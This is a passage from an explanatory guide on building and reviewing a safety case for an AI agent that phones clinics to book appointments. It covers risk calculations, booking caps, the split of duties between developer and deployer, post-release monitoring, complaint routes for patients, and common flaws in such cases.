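| Patients phoning about something urgent | Individual risk: at most a 1 in a million chance a year that the agent's calls cause a patient's death | Clinics' call records | Each clinic has a separate urgent line, which the agent cannot dial | No, it needs the clinics |
| Patients phoning for routine appointments | Cumulative limit: all companies' agents together add at most one day to the average wait at any clinic | Appointment records from before and after agents began calling | Every company reports its bookings | No, it needs the clinics, its rivals and the health service |
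| Reception staff | At most five hours of the agent's calls at any clinic in a week | The company's call records | Staff do no further work on a booking after the call | Yes |
| Clinics that lose money on unused appointments | Loss curve: one fault costs clinics €10,000 or more at most once in 10 years, and €100,000 or more at most once in 1,000 years | Tests of the booking cap and of staged updates | The model does not change without notice | No, it needs the model's developer |
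| Patients whose appointments the agent cancels by mistake | At most one wrong cancellation per 10,000 bookings | Test calls, then reports from clinics | Receptionists check the patient's date of birth before cancelling | No, it needs the clinics |

The first limit requires a calculation for each kind of patient:

yearly risk = urgent calls a year × chance that the agent seriously delays a call × chance that the delay is fatal

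Suppose an average patient makes one urgent call every 50 years, the agent seriously delays 1 in 200 of these calls when it shares their line, and 1 in 1,000 such delays is fatal. The average patient's annual risk of death from a delay is then 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is well within the limit. But a patient with a serious long-term illness might make ten urgent calls a year. That patient's risk is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit. If a separate urgent line cuts the chance of a serious delay to 1 in 20,000, the same patient's risk falls to 1 in 2 million. The claim therefore depends on the separate line, which only the clinic can provide.

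A cap of ten bookings a day at each clinic supports two of the other claims. First, it limits the staff time the agent uses. If a booking takes an average of one and a half four-minute calls, it uses six minutes of staff time, so the 50 bookings allowed in a five-day week use five hours. Second, the cap limits the damage from a faulty update that makes the agent book appointments nobody wants. If an unused appointment costs a clinic €50 and the company stops the agent within a day, the 200 clinics can lose at most 200 × 10 × €50 = €100,000 in total. Releasing the update to 20 clinics first reduces this maximum to €10,000.

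A claim that the company cannot support alone still belongs in the case. The company should get a written commitment from whoever controls the missing support, and a reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported until the company has that commitment. For example, if the health service will not add up the bookings from every company's agents, the company can show only how many bookings its own agents make.

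### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety work, done by the developer of a general-purpose model, from downstream work, which assesses a product in its setting. Developers test what the model can do and try to make it misbehave, usually without a particular product in mind. Downstream assessors start from the setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on how hard it can press. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

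The booking company deploys the model, so it has to identify what could go wrong at a clinic. McDermid and colleagues describe a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers use a list of guide words to think of ways a system might depart from its intended behaviour. Four of those words already produce a useful list for the agent:

| Guide word | What the agent might do |
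|---|---|
| Omission | Fail to tell the clinic that its user no longer needs an appointment |
| Commission | Book an appointment that nobody asked for |
| Too much | Keep phoning back when the receptionist asks for something it cannot provide |
| Other than | Cancel the appointment of another patient with the same name |

The developer knows more about why these things happen and how often. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers pass on general classes of failure, which each deployer then interprets for its own setting, though they call the idea speculative. For example, a model may do worse in conditions unlike its training data. A driverless car might encounter different road signs across a national border. The booking company might have to test the agent with receptionists who have strong regional accents.

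The developer also controls when the model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that a provider may update a model without the system's owner having any say. For the booking company, such an update could reach all 200 clinics on the same day. This would bypass the staged release and raise the possible loss from €10,000 to €100,000. The contract should therefore let the company stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

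The company might also use a second AI model to monitor calls and catch mistakes. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so the safety case should credit the second model only with the errors it catches in tests on recorded calls.

They propose a similar division for regulators. Each sector's regulator would assess uses within its sector, while a national AI regulator would handle risks that cross several, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport failing in the same way at once. A health regulator could judge the calls to clinics but would not normally know that the same model also books trains. They don't specify who would add up the calls from several companies to one clinic. The health service seems best placed to do this, since it has a relationship with every clinic and could require the figures.

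### Monitoring after release

*A Structured Approach* reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. For the booking company, most of these links are easy to make because each limit already contains something to count.

The company should report both rates and totals. Staff minutes per booking and wrong cancellations per 10,000 bookings show whether the agent is getting better or worse. Total staff hours at each clinic show whether the clinic can cope. If the company halved the staff time per booking while its bookings rose tenfold, total staff time would be five times as large.

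The company needs about 30,000 bookings without a wrong cancellation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. At 4,000 bookings a week, that takes seven and a half weeks. Until then, the claim depends mainly on test calls and on receptionists checking dates of birth.

Even a clean record may be misleading, because a patient who arrives to find their appointment gone will complain to the clinic, which may not know that an agent was involved. The company could ask ten clinics to log every problem with its calls for a month, then check how many also reached it through its normal reporting channel. If the clinics logged 40 and only four reached the company, it should assume that the true number elsewhere is about ten times the number reported to it. The company also needs the number of abandoned calls from the clinics' phone systems.

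### Notice and complaint routes for non-users

Finding the company responsible can be hard even for a technically skilled victim. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 attack, but nothing in the traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. Hugging Face made the link only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's own. A clinic receptionist has far fewer technical resources than Hugging Face's security staff.

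Public descriptions of agents rarely mention a remedy for such people. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents and related systems: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded whether a reader could find certain information in each document.

| What they looked for | Clearly present | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
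|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Shi and DiFranzo did not count notice separately, but they report that documents that acknowledged effects on third parties rarely gave those people notice, a reference for the action or a way to dispute it. The only clear way to challenge an action came from work on AI design in general, not from a description of an actual agent.

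These counts don't show how many deployed agents lack a complaint route. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of taking a random sample, and one person did the main coding without an independent second coder. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaint route. However, only one of the 17 other sources clearly described a way to challenge an action, so the type of document does not fully explain why complaint routes were missing. A company with good private procedures would also score badly, though outsiders can make little use of procedures they cannot find.

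The booking company could follow their advice with little effort. At the start of each call, the agent could say that it is an AI, name the company and give a reference number, which the receptionist adds to the booking. A patient who loses an appointment could then quote the number to the company without needing an account. The company should say who reviews complaints, how quickly they do so, and what the patient can get, such as help finding another appointment that week. Shi and DiFranzo add that affected people should see only the part of the record that concerns them, and that the company should keep records long enough for them to discover the problem. A patient may not learn of a wrong cancellation until the day of the appointment, so if clinics book three months ahead, deleting records after 30 days would be too soon.

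### When the company needs a new case

Some changes need only a new calculation. If the company wants to make 4,400 bookings a week instead of 4,000, it can check the limits again with the higher figure. A tenfold rise needs a new safety case because measurements at the old volume would be little help in predicting the effects of the new one. The agent's calls would take an average of 20 hours of staff time a week at each clinic instead of two, and waiting times grow much faster than the number of calls when a phone line is nearly full.

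Other companies could also cause the rise. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Google announced on 17 November 2026 that Gemini could phone businesses, and that Google is offering the feature free in six countries. The booking company can cap its own calls but not Google's, so it should base the trigger on the clinics' counts of calls from all agents, not just on its own bookings.

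The case should list the other triggers in advance, including a new model version and any new power, such as letting the agent reschedule other family members' appointments. If a clinic replaces its receptionists with an AI system, the evidence from calls with human staff no longer applies there. After a death or serious delay that might involve the agent, calls to the clinic concerned should stop until somebody has investigated, even if the overall rates are within limits.

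In a similar example from Porter and colleagues, the city publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the robotaxi service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. Publishing the figures matters for the clinics too, because otherwise only the company would know that it had passed a trigger, and it would lose money by acting on that knowledge.

### Faults to look for in a finished case

A reviewer can first check each row of the register against the claims to see whether the drafter has moved victims into the "environment". For example, the booking company might list "clinic telephone systems and their callers" there. The telephones belong there, but including the callers removes the patients from the argument.

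A convenient baseline is harder to spot because the figures may all be accurate. The company could truthfully report that its agent's calls last four minutes, only one minute longer than a patient's. But if a patient needs one call per booking and the agent needs one and a half on average, the agent spends six minutes per booking and the patient three. *A Structured Approach* found that studies often claim a system is "no worse than" another without saying whether anyone had shown the other to be safe. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe.

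Loss curves and F-N curves can leave out the largest accidents. The company's list of accidents might end at €10,000, the most that a staged update could cost, and omit a change by the developer that affects every clinic at once. It might also include one clinic's blocked phone line but not 200 blocked lines on the same morning, when several patients could die. A reviewer can ask the company to identify the largest accident the agent could physically cause.

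An implausibly small probability often means that the drafter has treated copies of the agent as independent. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly at any one clinic on a given day. If failures at the 200 clinics were independent, the chance of it failing at all of them on the same day would be 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. If most bad failures come from a fault in the shared model, the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000.

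An accurate average can hide a large effect on a small group. If the wait grows by ten days at ten clinics and not at all at the other 190, the average rise is half a day, which is within a limit of one day. This is why the company's claim applies to "any clinic". Habli and colleagues note that lists of protected characteristics can also miss small groups of people who combine several of them. They suggest looking for unusual cases in the data, because a model is more likely to get these wrong.

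An average can even improve when people give up. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports complaints from some British patients who stopped going to the doctor because an AI "receptionist" could not understand them. If a clinic calculates its average wait only from the patients who get an appointment, it leaves out the waits of those who gave up.
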